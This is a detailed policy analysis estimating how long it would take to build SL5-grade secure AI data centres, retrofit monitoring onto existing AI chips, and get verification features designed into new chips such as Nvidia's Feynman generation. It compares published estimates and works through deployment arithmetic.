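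Nevo's figure of two to three years is for a programme across several US agencies, covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Full-scale sites would come only after successful prototypes and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The proposal gives no separate date for these sites, so the programme might end with working pilots and tested components while the large sites were still under construction.

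Based on the construction estimates in the previous section, a company that began designing a secure building this month, with land, permits and power already arranged, would finish roughly between October 2028 and October 2029. That fits the task force's target but leaves almost no room for a late start. A conversion begun this month could be ready between December 2027 and December 2028, if suitable chips exist by then.

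Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the models that most need SL5 will exist before any of these dates, and even before the July 2027 target for Anthropic's general hardening.

### Switching to SL5 within six months

The six-month switch that the SL5 Task Force wants looks feasible only for a site that already has secure walls, shielded racks, suitable chips and a separate network. The company would spend the six months moving the weights in, deleting copies elsewhere, cutting outside connections and getting its software tested and signed. It would also have to screen outside data for hidden attacks before bringing it in, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect those planted by a skilled attacker.

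An owner who had done nothing in advance could not convert an ordinary site to high security within a six-month deadline, because converting even a single building would take 12 to 24 months.

A prepared site also has to follow some of the rules before the switch. If the owner let unvetted visitors and contractors walk around a future Red Zone for two years, one of them could hide a device there, and the owner would have to search the whole building after the decision to switch. Controlling access from the first day of construction and inspecting all equipment on arrival would be safer, but the owner would then pay for guards, escorts and inspections for years, even if the company never adopted SL5.

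## How long would it take to add monitoring to chips already in use?

Inspectors could start counting chips within weeks, and Nvidia's location software already runs on more than 100,000 of its processors. Neither method shows what an owner is computing. Devices that could show this, such as network taps and secure processors, would probably take one to two and a half years to reach a first large site and two to five years to reach most chips.

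The times in this table are rough judgements. They assume that governments pay for the work and that owners cooperate from the first day.

| Method | Status in December 2026 | First large site | Most chips under the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Ready | Weeks | 6 to 12 months |
| Location software | In use | Days to weeks | 3 to 12 months, if older chips support it |
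| Power meters and other sensors | Meters exist, analysis needs research | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years |
| Network taps | Parts exist, complete system still on paper | 12 to 24 months | 2 to 4 years |
| Secure processor in a sealed casing | Needs development | 18 to 30 months | 3 to 5 years |

### Inspectors, chip counts and cameras

Physical inspections need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they would work. Owners would first tell a regulator how many AI chips they have and where, and the regulator would record this in a registry. Inspectors would then visit each site, count the chips and check the identifiers of a random sample against the registry. They would also install cameras facing the racks and monitor the doors used to move equipment, so that nobody could move chips unnoticed between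 visits.

Inspectors can check a fairly small random sample instead of all 50,000 chips in a building. Cankaya gives the formula in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a fraction *p* of the chips has a problem, *n* random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, 300 checks would reveal it 95 per cent of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site.

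Scher and Thiergart think a registry would take less than a year to set up, and full monitoring of doors and perimeters less than two years. Like all their estimates, these assume political will comparable to what the US showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing, unless they have been disconnected. If an agreement required owners to stop using some of their chips, staff could unplug them and remove them from the racks, and a camera could confirm that they stayed out. A government could therefore check a temporary shutdown at known sites within days or weeks, long before it could check a rule about which models an owner may train.

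### Location checks by signal delay

A server at a known location sends a message to a chip and measures how long the chip takes to reply with an attestation of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply over fibre arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The method can therefore rule out distant locations, but it gives only a region, not an exact location, because cables rarely run in straight lines.

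Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* describes Nvidia's December 2025 location check. Customers install a program on their servers that measures the communication delay to Nvidia's servers, which can indicate the country a chip is in. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a security certificate built into each chip signs the data, and US export officials can compare the result with the address on the export licence. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, adds that the program records power use, how busy the chips are, and traffic between them. The program cannot switch a chip off.

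Nvidia says the product, called Fleet Intelligence, covers over 100,000 data centre chips. That is about half a per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world. Until now its use was voluntary, so a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia now requires non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install it. The announcement includes no figures for how accurate the location checks are.

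Cost should not slow this down much. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) estimated that such a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The industry has publicly resisted a legal requirement. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

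Older chips may take longer. Nvidia offered the location check first on its Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. In December 2025, it said it was looking at options for those two generations.

The check relies on a secret key inside the chip. A determined state might extract that key and use it to make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore allow two to four years for a version that a state could not easily fool. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

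The Foundation for American Innovation argues that location software is useful even without this protection, because a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. That seems right for commercial smuggling, but a government hiding a national AI project would have the resources to do it.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but Nvidia's figure of 100,000 chips makes that claim less convincing.

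### Software that limits or measures use

Regulators could also require new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Scher and Thiergart describe an operating licence that lets a chip run for a fixed time or amount of computing. To renew it, the owner might have to report what the chip had been doing. The regulator could deliver licences on a disk, so the method would also work at a site with no outside network connection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to three years, but think existing chips are very unlikely to enforce such a licence against a state. Foster plans to propose a licence requirement next year, according to Infobae.

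Another option is to use the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have. These keep data and programs hidden from the owner of the server while the chip attests to what it is running. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout because the hardware is already in place. The chip would produce a cryptographic record of its work, and the parties to an agreement could later check the details in a neutral data centre they had built together.

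The main doubt is whether today's chips are secure enough. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points to cheap attacks that have already broken Nvidia's version. It also says that someone who controls the server can reset or forge a chip's usage counters. Programs that read those counters, such as fleet monitoring software, therefore depend partly on the owner's honesty.

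Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't rely on the counters. A checker sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number and times the answer. Some puzzles keep the chip's matrix-multiplication units busy, and others fill its memory or consist of steps it must do in order. A chip that is secretly doing other work should answer late. In their experiments, the delays revealed patterns of use, but the researchers present them as indications, not proof. The puzzles also use power and take up computing time that the owner would otherwise sell.

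### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter on the cable to a rack or hall records how much electricity the computers use. The checker would seal the meter, collect its readings and compare them with what the owner declared. The meters are ordinary equipment, and fitting them at one site would take months at most.

The readings are harder to interpret. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so a hall of 10,000 should use about 13 megawatts when all are busy. If the owner said half were idle and the meter still read 13 megawatts, the checker would have good reason to question the claim. But an error of 2 per cent in the reading or the prediction would be 260 kilowatts, as much as 200 chips use. The prediction is also less reliable where old chips, new chips and ordinary servers share a hall.

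A better use for sensors is compute accounting, in which the checker tries to account for all the work that the chips could have done. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares what it ran, and the checker reruns small random samples of that work on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. If confirmed work accounts for 7 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 could have kept about 278 chips running all month. A checker who cares only about projects with thousands of chips could accept that gap.

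This method depends on research that Baker and colleagues list as unfinished. Researchers still have to work out how efficiently a given program should run on a given cluster and how much power it should then use. Checkers also need tests to detect programs and data that an owner has designed to pass the partial re-run, and the servers need enclosures that reveal tampering.

AI could do some of the analysis. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude used measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether a cluster was training a model or running one. It is still unclear whether an AI could do this reliably if the cluster's owner were trying to mislead it.

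Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding sensors that record chip activity would take one to three years, partly because manufacturers would need many months or even a couple of years to make enough of them.

### Network taps

A network tap can show much more than a power meter because it copies the data passing between machines. Companies already use taps widely. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, recorded trading traffic in Frankfurt with 60 tapping devices. Using taps to verify an AI agreement between rival states is harder because neither side trusts the other's equipment.

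Cankaya's design tries to satisfy both sides without a chip that they have to trust jointly:

1. Technicians divide the servers into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, so that all data enters and leaves each group through known cables. On each cable they fit an optical splitter, which sends a copy of the light to the tap. A basic splitter is just two glass fibres fused together, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope.
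2. The tap converts the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Both sides receive the hashes, but only the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the checker picks some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers confirm that the data fits the hashes, run the AI work again and check it against the rules. At least three separate systems do this, one trusted by the owner, one by the checker and one by a third party. A result can leave only if all of them agree.

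The checker learns whether the sampled work complied with the rules but never sees the model or the customers' questions. The isolated computers might take up only three racks. If 1 per cent of the work broke the rules and the checks were reliable, 300 random samples would find at least one violation 95 per cent of the time.

The re-run must give exactly the same answer as the original. AI chips round numbers at every step, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the result slightly. To solve this, Cankaya proposes that the owner record details such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. His software has reproduced results exactly for a small model, but he has not yet made it efficient.

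The complete system exists only as a design. Cankaya's open questions include how to install and power the taps securely, and whether a checker can account for all the traffic leaving a real AI server. Owners could also need filters to stop data leaking out through power lines. Manufacturers make the best existing filters in small numbers, mostly assembling and testing them by hand, and this method would not work for thousands of sites.

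Training would be harder to monitor than serving customers. A model answering questions passes a modest amount of text in and out of a group of servers, but during training the chips exchange far more data with each other. The checker would need either to monitor one boundary around the whole training cluster or to tap the cluster's fastest internal links. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether optical splitters can work at the speed of those links. A first system is therefore likely to monitor sites that run finished models, although many governments may worry more about training.

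Amodo has also run early tests of memory wiping, which could complement the taps. A checker fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for parts of it back to confirm that there is no room left for anything hidden. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of servers and hours for its disks. The owner would lose little computing time if the checker did this only occasionally.

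Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Epoch AI puts IT hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, so monitoring a gigawatt site would have to cost less than $3 billion, and ideally less than $300 million. He also wants deployment to take weeks or months, which is a design goal rather than a forecast.

### A secure processor in a sealed casing

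The most thorough retrofit puts a small trusted processor next to each AI chip or server. Technicians would switch the server off, connect the processor where it can observe the AI chip's work, and enclose both in a tamper-detecting casing. An inspector would have to watch or check the installation. The processor could then save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, and control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. If someone broke the casing, the processor could disable the AI chip.

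This could provide stronger evidence than a tap at the edge of a group, because it would observe the chip directly. It could also enforce a rule immediately, while a tap only produces evidence for later. But maintenance would be slower, because AI chips fail fairly often and every repair would mean opening a casing and having an inspector approve the new seal.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a retrofit that only confirms a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, then another year to mass-produce and fit. For the full design, which could enforce many kinds of rules, they estimate two to five years. They think a retrofit can be quicker than a new AI chip because the secure processor can be much simpler and slower.

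Building trust between rivals could take longer than the engineering. If the United States made the processor, China would suspect a hidden function, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese one. Cankaya points out that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore advises the field to give this approach low priority. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that rival states could make simple devices together in factories that use older chip technology.

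A domestic mandate would avoid much of this problem, because a US company could probably accept a processor that its own government had approved. The lower end of the two-to-five-year range is therefore more plausible for a domestic mandate than for an international agreement.

### Why the estimates differ

The published estimates run from weeks to five years, largely because they cover different amounts of work.

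| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Weeks or months | A target for installing taps made from existing parts |
| Harack and colleagues | Perhaps several months | Designing, building and installing simple devices outside the AI chip |
| Harack and colleagues | A few years of serious effort | Checking rules on AI computing in data centres |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 to 3 years | Sensors for chip activity, including network traffic |
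| Scher and Thiergart | 2 to 5 years | The full secure processor |
| Baker and colleagues | No date | Research problems that have to be solved first |

Harack and colleagues estimate that building and fitting a simple device might take only a few months. Verification would take longer because a checker also needs the neutral data centre, software to analyse the evidence, and a way to inspect all the hardware. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing if an agreement took effect today, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. They say the difficulty, cost and time of using network devices at scale remain unclear.

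Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that owners could get around both the chips' own security features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. A government could therefore install taps by its deadline and still not have evidence it could rely on. A mandate would need a separate deadline for the system to pass hostile testing, in which skilled teams try to defeat it.

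The one year that Scher and Thiergart allow for mass production and fitting may also be out of date, because the world probably had a few million high-performance AI chips when they wrote and now has several times as many.

### Fitting devices to millions of servers

With about 20 million chips and eight per server, there are about 2.5 million servers. If one team fits devices to ten servers a day and works 250 days a year, it completes 2,500 servers a year. Finishing all of them in one year would take about 1,000 teams of four, or 4,000 technicians, which is manageable for a large industry.

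The starting figure of 20.2 million could be too high. Koopmanschap and Barten present it as a number of chips, but many estimates measure computing power instead. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, which could be a quite different number of physical chips. If the 20.2 million were also H100-equivalents and the average chip was as powerful as two H100s, there would be only about 10 million chips, and 500 teams would be enough.

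Newer racks change the result even more, because the number of jobs depends on whether technicians can fit one device for a whole 72-chip rack or have to open every server in it. The table is based on all 20 million chips being in the same type of equipment.

| Where the device goes | Chips per job | Jobs in total | Jobs per team per day | Teams needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each eight-chip server | 8 | 2,500,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
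| Outside links of a 72-chip rack, quick job | 72 | 278,000 | 10 | 111 |
| Outside links of a 72-chip rack, full-day job | 72 | 278,000 | 1 | 1,111 |
| Edge of a four-rack group, full-day job | 288 | 69,000 | 1 | 278 |
| Each chip separately | 1 | 20,000,000 | 20 | 4,000 |

Dense racks therefore save labour only if the device goes on the cables outside the rack. Fitting a secure processor beside every chip would take longer in a dense rack than in an older server, because technicians would have to disconnect liquid cooling and work in tighter spaces. Factories would also have to make 20 million of these processors, or about 55,000 a day to finish in a year.

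Lost computing time is a smaller problem. If every server were off for half a day, owners would lose about 0.14 per cent of a year's output. The loss would be larger if a training run had to stop each time a server was switched off, so owners would probably schedule the work between runs.

The number of teams also depends on which companies the mandate covers. A rule for only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which have about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, might need 250 teams at the first rate in the table. Manufacturers would also have to start fitting devices to new servers before delivery, or the teams' work would never end.

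### Can closer access replace missing technology?

A state with skilled engineers and physical control of its chips might defeat the quick methods by forging software reports, tampering with a sensor or keeping some work out of the records. Methods that could withstand such a state mostly need years of development, so a sceptic could say that early monitoring would only catch owners who were not trying very hard to cheat.

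Scher and Thiergart reply that a checker can often make up for missing technology with closer access. If no casing reliably reveals tampering, cameras and guards can watch the servers. If a chip's location signature might be forged, an inspector can check the chip in person. The owner loses some secrecy with each of these substitutes, as this rough comparison shows.

| What is missing | What could replace it | What the owner reveals |
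|---|---|---|
| Reliable location signatures | Visits to read the chips' identifiers | The site's exact address and size |
| Tamper-proof casings | Cameras, seals and guards beside the racks | Equipment layout and staff movements |
| Reliable monitoring of training | Inspected limits on the links between groups of chips | Network design |
| Automatic checks of what ran | Access to code, records and staff | Research methods and possibly customer data |

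Limiting the links between chips, for example, doesn't require any access to code. Engineers could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for many groups to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would check the cables, and cameras would monitor them. The owner could still serve customers but couldn't do large training runs at that site while the limits were in place.

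People can also provide evidence from the start. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and also suggest interviewing staff. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret project that needed hundreds of engineers would be much more likely to be exposed than one that needed ten.

A cheating state also has to avoid detection every time. Cankaya argues that this favours the checker, since one discovered violation may be enough to expose the project. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught, multiplied by the harm of being caught, exceeds the expected benefit. But equipment faults can look like violations, and a state could blame a real violation on a fault. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, because otherwise a broken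 sensor might cause a diplomatic crisis.

Closer access could also conflict with the security requirements. Under the draft SL5 standard, a foreign inspector would need a constant escort, and the owner would still worry that the inspector could leave a listening device behind. A national regulator could avoid most of these problems by sending inspectors with security clearance, so quick methods would be easier to use within a country than between rival countries.

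Harack and colleagues suggest that states prepare for an international agreement by starting now to keep AI data centres apart from sensitive military equipment, so that an inspector could enter one without seeing other secrets. This is easy when a government is still choosing a site, but moving an existing data centre out of a military base could take as long as building a new one.

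## How long until new chips have verification built in?

If new chips had verification features built in, owners would not need to fit monitoring devices. Nvidia could change its chips' firmware within about two months. Changing the chip itself takes more than two years, so a redesigned chip could ship at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Even if every chipmaker adopted similar features, the redesigned chips would probably not provide 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power until 2031 or 2032.

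### How a chip gets from design to data centre

An AI chip goes through six main stages:

1. Architects decide what the chip will contain, for example whether it gets its own protected store for secret keys.
2. Engineers turn that plan into detailed circuits, simulate them to find mistakes and lay them out.
3. The company sends the finished layout to a factory, usually one run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Engineers call this step tapeout.
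4. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, and packaging plants join each finished chip to its memory.
5. Engineers test the first samples. A serious fault in the circuits can mean a corrected layout and another tapeout.
6. Suppliers mount the chips on circuit boards, build the boards into racks and ship the racks to data centres.

A security feature that needs its own circuits has to be in the design before tapeout. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to tell chip makers what they need while the architecture is still open, and to write the features into purchase contracts.

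Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, shows how long the later stages take. Nvidia added Rubin to its public roadmap in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren* reports that the first samples went out in February 2026, and Nvidia says volume shipments began in the third quarter. That is more than two years after the public announcement, and the design work probably started well before it.

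Customers then have to install the racks. Nvidia says this takes six months at a prepared site, or as little as 14 days if the equipment arrives in factory-built containers, which it plans to offer from early 2027.

### Chip, board or firmware

An informal 2026 estimate, based on one person's conversations with semiconductor companies, gives lead times for changes at three levels. It covers only Nvidia, but the companies reportedly follow similar schedules because they all use TSMC.

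| What changes | Estimated lead time | When the maker has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The chip itself | More than 2 years | Before tapeout |
| The circuit board around the chip | A few months to add a small controller, longer if the memory changes | Before board assembly |
| Firmware | A few weeks in theory, 1 to 2 months in practice | At almost any time, even after sale |

On these figures, firmware changes could reach most Rubin chips, and board changes could be ready for Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. A manufacturer can also introduce a change partway through a generation's production run. The earliest chips would lack it, but fewer would need a retrofit later.

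One idea is to put a controller on the board that fingerprints each set of model weights sent to the chip. A chip that serves customers reuses the same weights, while training changes them constantly, so a few thousand different fingerprints would suggest ordinary use and far more would suggest training.

However, an AI chip's main memory sits beside the processor in the same package, a layout that heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* describes for Rubin. A controller elsewhere on the board could therefore detect weights arriving, but not the changes that training makes to them inside the package. The chip's own firmware would have to report those changes, so the checker would again have to trust the chip.

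### Whether a redesign could make the 2028 generation

According to the same estimate, Feynman is the earliest Nvidia generation that could include a change to the chip, and only if Nvidia could accommodate it immediately. The estimate was made before Rubin shipped, and the schedule has tightened since. TweakTown, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, reports that Nvidia aims to mass-produce and release Feynman in the second half of 2028.

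Rubin's samples arrived about six to eight months before its volume shipments. If Feynman follows the same pattern, Nvidia will need samples between about November 2027 and June 2028, and will have to finalise the chip's layout (tapeout) some months before that. A government that asked for a new feature this month might therefore have a year or less before tapeout. That could be enough time for a small addition to an existing security block, but it looks too short for a new way of protecting memory, especially as Feynman already combines stacked processors with a new TSMC manufacturing process.

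A later version of Feynman may be more realistic. The Next Platform expects a "Feynman Ultra", which Nvidia has not announced. Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra for the year after Rubin, so a similar gap would put Feynman Ultra in 2029.

Nvidia's dates can also slip. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra, is more than 12 months late. Nvidia said in July that its roadmap was intact. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but did not address the Kyber reports, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026). Huang resigned in November. Nvidia's board expects the roadmap to continue without interruption, but UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reports doubts among suppliers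 about Feynman's specifications and timing. It also reports that a memory shortage has pushed the main increase in Rubin production into the first half of 2027.

A delay before tapeout could give engineers time to add a security feature. After tapeout, it would only make the compliant chip arrive later.

### What today's chips can already do

Current data centre chips already offer attestation, and some offer confidential computing. Another useful feature is secure boot, which checks that the maker has signed the firmware before the chip runs it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some verification methods could build on such features with only a firmware or driver update.

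These features don't yet form a complete system. Aarne calls them a patchwork in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* and wants to extend them across whole data centres. He points out that a government can't mandate verifiability, or sign an agreement about it, without precise standards that define it. Chip designers also need a specification before they can draw circuits. If NIST took until 2028 or 2029 to finish a standard, as its work on other AI standards suggests, a designer who waited for it would be too late to build it into Feynman.

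The protection also may not hold against a state. Rollback protection, for example, is meant to stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware that lacks a new restriction. Nvidia's H100 appears to have it, but Scher and Thiergart think this version is probably not secure enough. If they are right, a regulator could send out new monitoring firmware within two months, but a determined owner could remove it.

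### What the SL5 draft asks of a chip

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes that an attacker may control the server, tap the cables between chips or physically attack the hardware. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Requirement | Position today | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in secret identity, a protected key store and attestation | Partly available, but of uncertain strength against states | Possibly new silicon |
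| Memory that the server cannot read | Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the server's main processor for this | New silicon |
| Encrypted links between chips | Varies by chip | New silicon if the chip has no encryption circuits |
| A check that all code is signed, including the AI workload | Blackwell relies on the main processor for this too | Firmware, and perhaps new silicon |
| Tamper protection for the processor and its memory | Makers leave physical attacks out of their security assumptions | New silicon or packaging, or a sealed casing |

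Even if a chip ran only signed code, an attacker who controlled the server could leak secrets by running permitted operations in a certain order. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip controls access to its own memory and its firmware checks the order of operations. They consider this promising but don't know whether such checks would be practical for training or for research on a model's inner workings.

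Someone could also tamper with a chip before it reaches the buyer. A hidden circuit added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Under the draft, chip makers would therefore have to guard against tampering throughout design, manufacturing and assembly, and buyers would test a sample of chips on arrival, for example by trying to load unsigned code. Meeting SL5 therefore depends partly on Nvidia and its suppliers, which an AI company can influence only as a customer.

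Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable chips as an open question, and the answer matters a lot for their target of having SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. If the new memory protection were not ready for Feynman and arrived a year later, a company could finish a secure building on time and have no fully compliant chips to put in it.

Another option is a chip that can run models but is deliberately bad at training them. Inspectors could leave these chips unmonitored under an agreement that restricted only training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take at least two years to develop and test one, and more time to mass-produce it. They doubt it would stop a skilled state, which might approximate the missing operations or run them on other chips. It could still work under a domestic mandate, because companies are less likely to try such workarounds and employees might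 report them.

### How quickly new chips would outnumber old ones

When the first compliant chip ships, every AI chip already in use will lack the new features. Suppose the world's total AI computing power multiplies by *g* each year, no chips retire, and every chip sold from a certain date complies. After *t* years, the total will have grown by a factor of *g*ᵗ while the old chips' computing power stays the same, so the compliant share will be 1 − 1/*g*ᵗ.

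| Growth per year (*g*) | Compliant after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 3.3 years |
| 2.6 | 62% | 85% | 94% | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% | 2.1 years |

The best current estimate of yearly growth in computing capacity is about 2.6-fold, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. Growth has slowed since 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled. New capacity added per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

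The formula optimistically assumes that all new chips comply from the first day, but Nvidia keeps selling older chips after it launches new ones. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue, less than a fifth, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). In the same quarter, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China, about four years after the first Hopper chips went on sale. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that past generations took around four years after launch to fall below half of Nvidia's total computing power.

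If the compliant share of sales rose steadily from zero to 100 per cent over one year, compliant chips would take about 2.9 years to reach 90 per cent of all computing power, instead of 2.4. A government could shorten the changeover by banning sales of the old design, but that could create a shortage. Factories can't expand quickly. Nvidia says one supplier of the base layers on which it mounts its chips expects to start production under a new expansion agreement in the second half of 2027, with the extra capacity due in the third quarter of 2028.

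### Adding the design time

If a redesign started this month and took two years, compliant chips would start shipping in December 2028. If the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year and all new chips complied from that date, compliant chips would hold half of it by about September 2029 and 90 per cent by about May 2031. If the changeover to compliant chips took a year instead, they would reach 90 per cent in late 2031, or in late 2032 if the redesign also took three years.

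Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to "saturate the compute stock". The calculation here gives 4.4 to 5.9 years for 90 per cent of computing power to be compliant, so the upper half of their range looks much more plausible than the lower half. Two years would barely cover the design. But they don't say what share would count as saturation, and half of all computing power could be compliant after about 2.7 years. They expect adding a secure processor to existing chips or servers to take one to three years.

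The Chip Security Act could take longer still. Its first requirement has to use techniques that are already feasible, which probably means firmware, and its stronger requirement might not come until December 2030. The Commerce Department's assessment could take until December 2028, which would leave a chip maker that waited for it two years, barely enough for a redesign. If compliant chips first shipped at the December 2030 deadline, similar growth would bring them to 90 per cent only in 2033.

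An international agreement to limit AI could slow the changeover if it restricted chip production. If the total stock grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, compliant chips would make up 90 per cent of it 5.7 years after the first one appeared. A government that wanted to halt AI development quickly would therefore have to rely mainly on inspecting or retrofitting old chips.

### The old chips don't go away

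The compliant share of chips can reach 90 per cent without a single old chip leaving service. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year until compliant chips appeared in December 2028, roughly 260 million H100-equivalents would lack the new features, and all of them could still be running in 2031. If the total only doubled each year, the figure would be about 120 million.

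A secret project with a fixed number of those old chips could also train better models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Owners have little reason to scrap old chips. Observer reports that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Where electricity is scarce, an owner might replace old chips with more efficient ones, but would probably sell the old ones to someone with spare power.

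A mandate would therefore need a separate plan for retiring, retrofitting or monitoring the old chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking resales early and offering small owners, such as universities and start-ups, tax incentives to move their chips into large data centres. Old chips would gradually become a smaller share of the total as new ones are installed, but the remaining ones would still need to be covered by the plan.

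### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Nvidia's redesign would cover only its own chips. These account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. If only Nvidia complied and it supplied 60 per cent of new computing power, compliant chips would make up about 51 per cent of the total after two years of 2.6-fold annual growth, and their share could never exceed 60 per cent.

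Google's share may be rising. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. Microsoft has also designed its own AI processor. These companies could redesign their chips at the same time as Nvidia, so the total delay would depend on the slowest maker. But a maker that had just finalised the design of a new chip might have to wait for its next generation.

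Google and Amazon have an advantage because they run many of their own chips in their own data centres. They control the firmware, boards and buildings as well as the chip design, so they could test the whole system together. They could also make up for a missing chip feature with closer monitoring at the site. That would not help with systems Google sells to others.

A US mandate could not make Huawei redesign its Ascend chips for use in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors by October 2025, and 7 per cent of that number alone would be about 7,700. That is within the range of thousands of chips that international checks would be meant to cover.

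China might agree to add similar features under a treaty, but each country would want proof that the other's chips contained them. Inspectors would have to compare the designs with finished chips and watch the factories. Scher and Thiergart think factory inspections could start in less than a year. The number of production lines should be manageable, because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Agreeing on the features and redesigning the chips would take much longer, and Huawei would need its own tapeout even if Nvidia had already finished.

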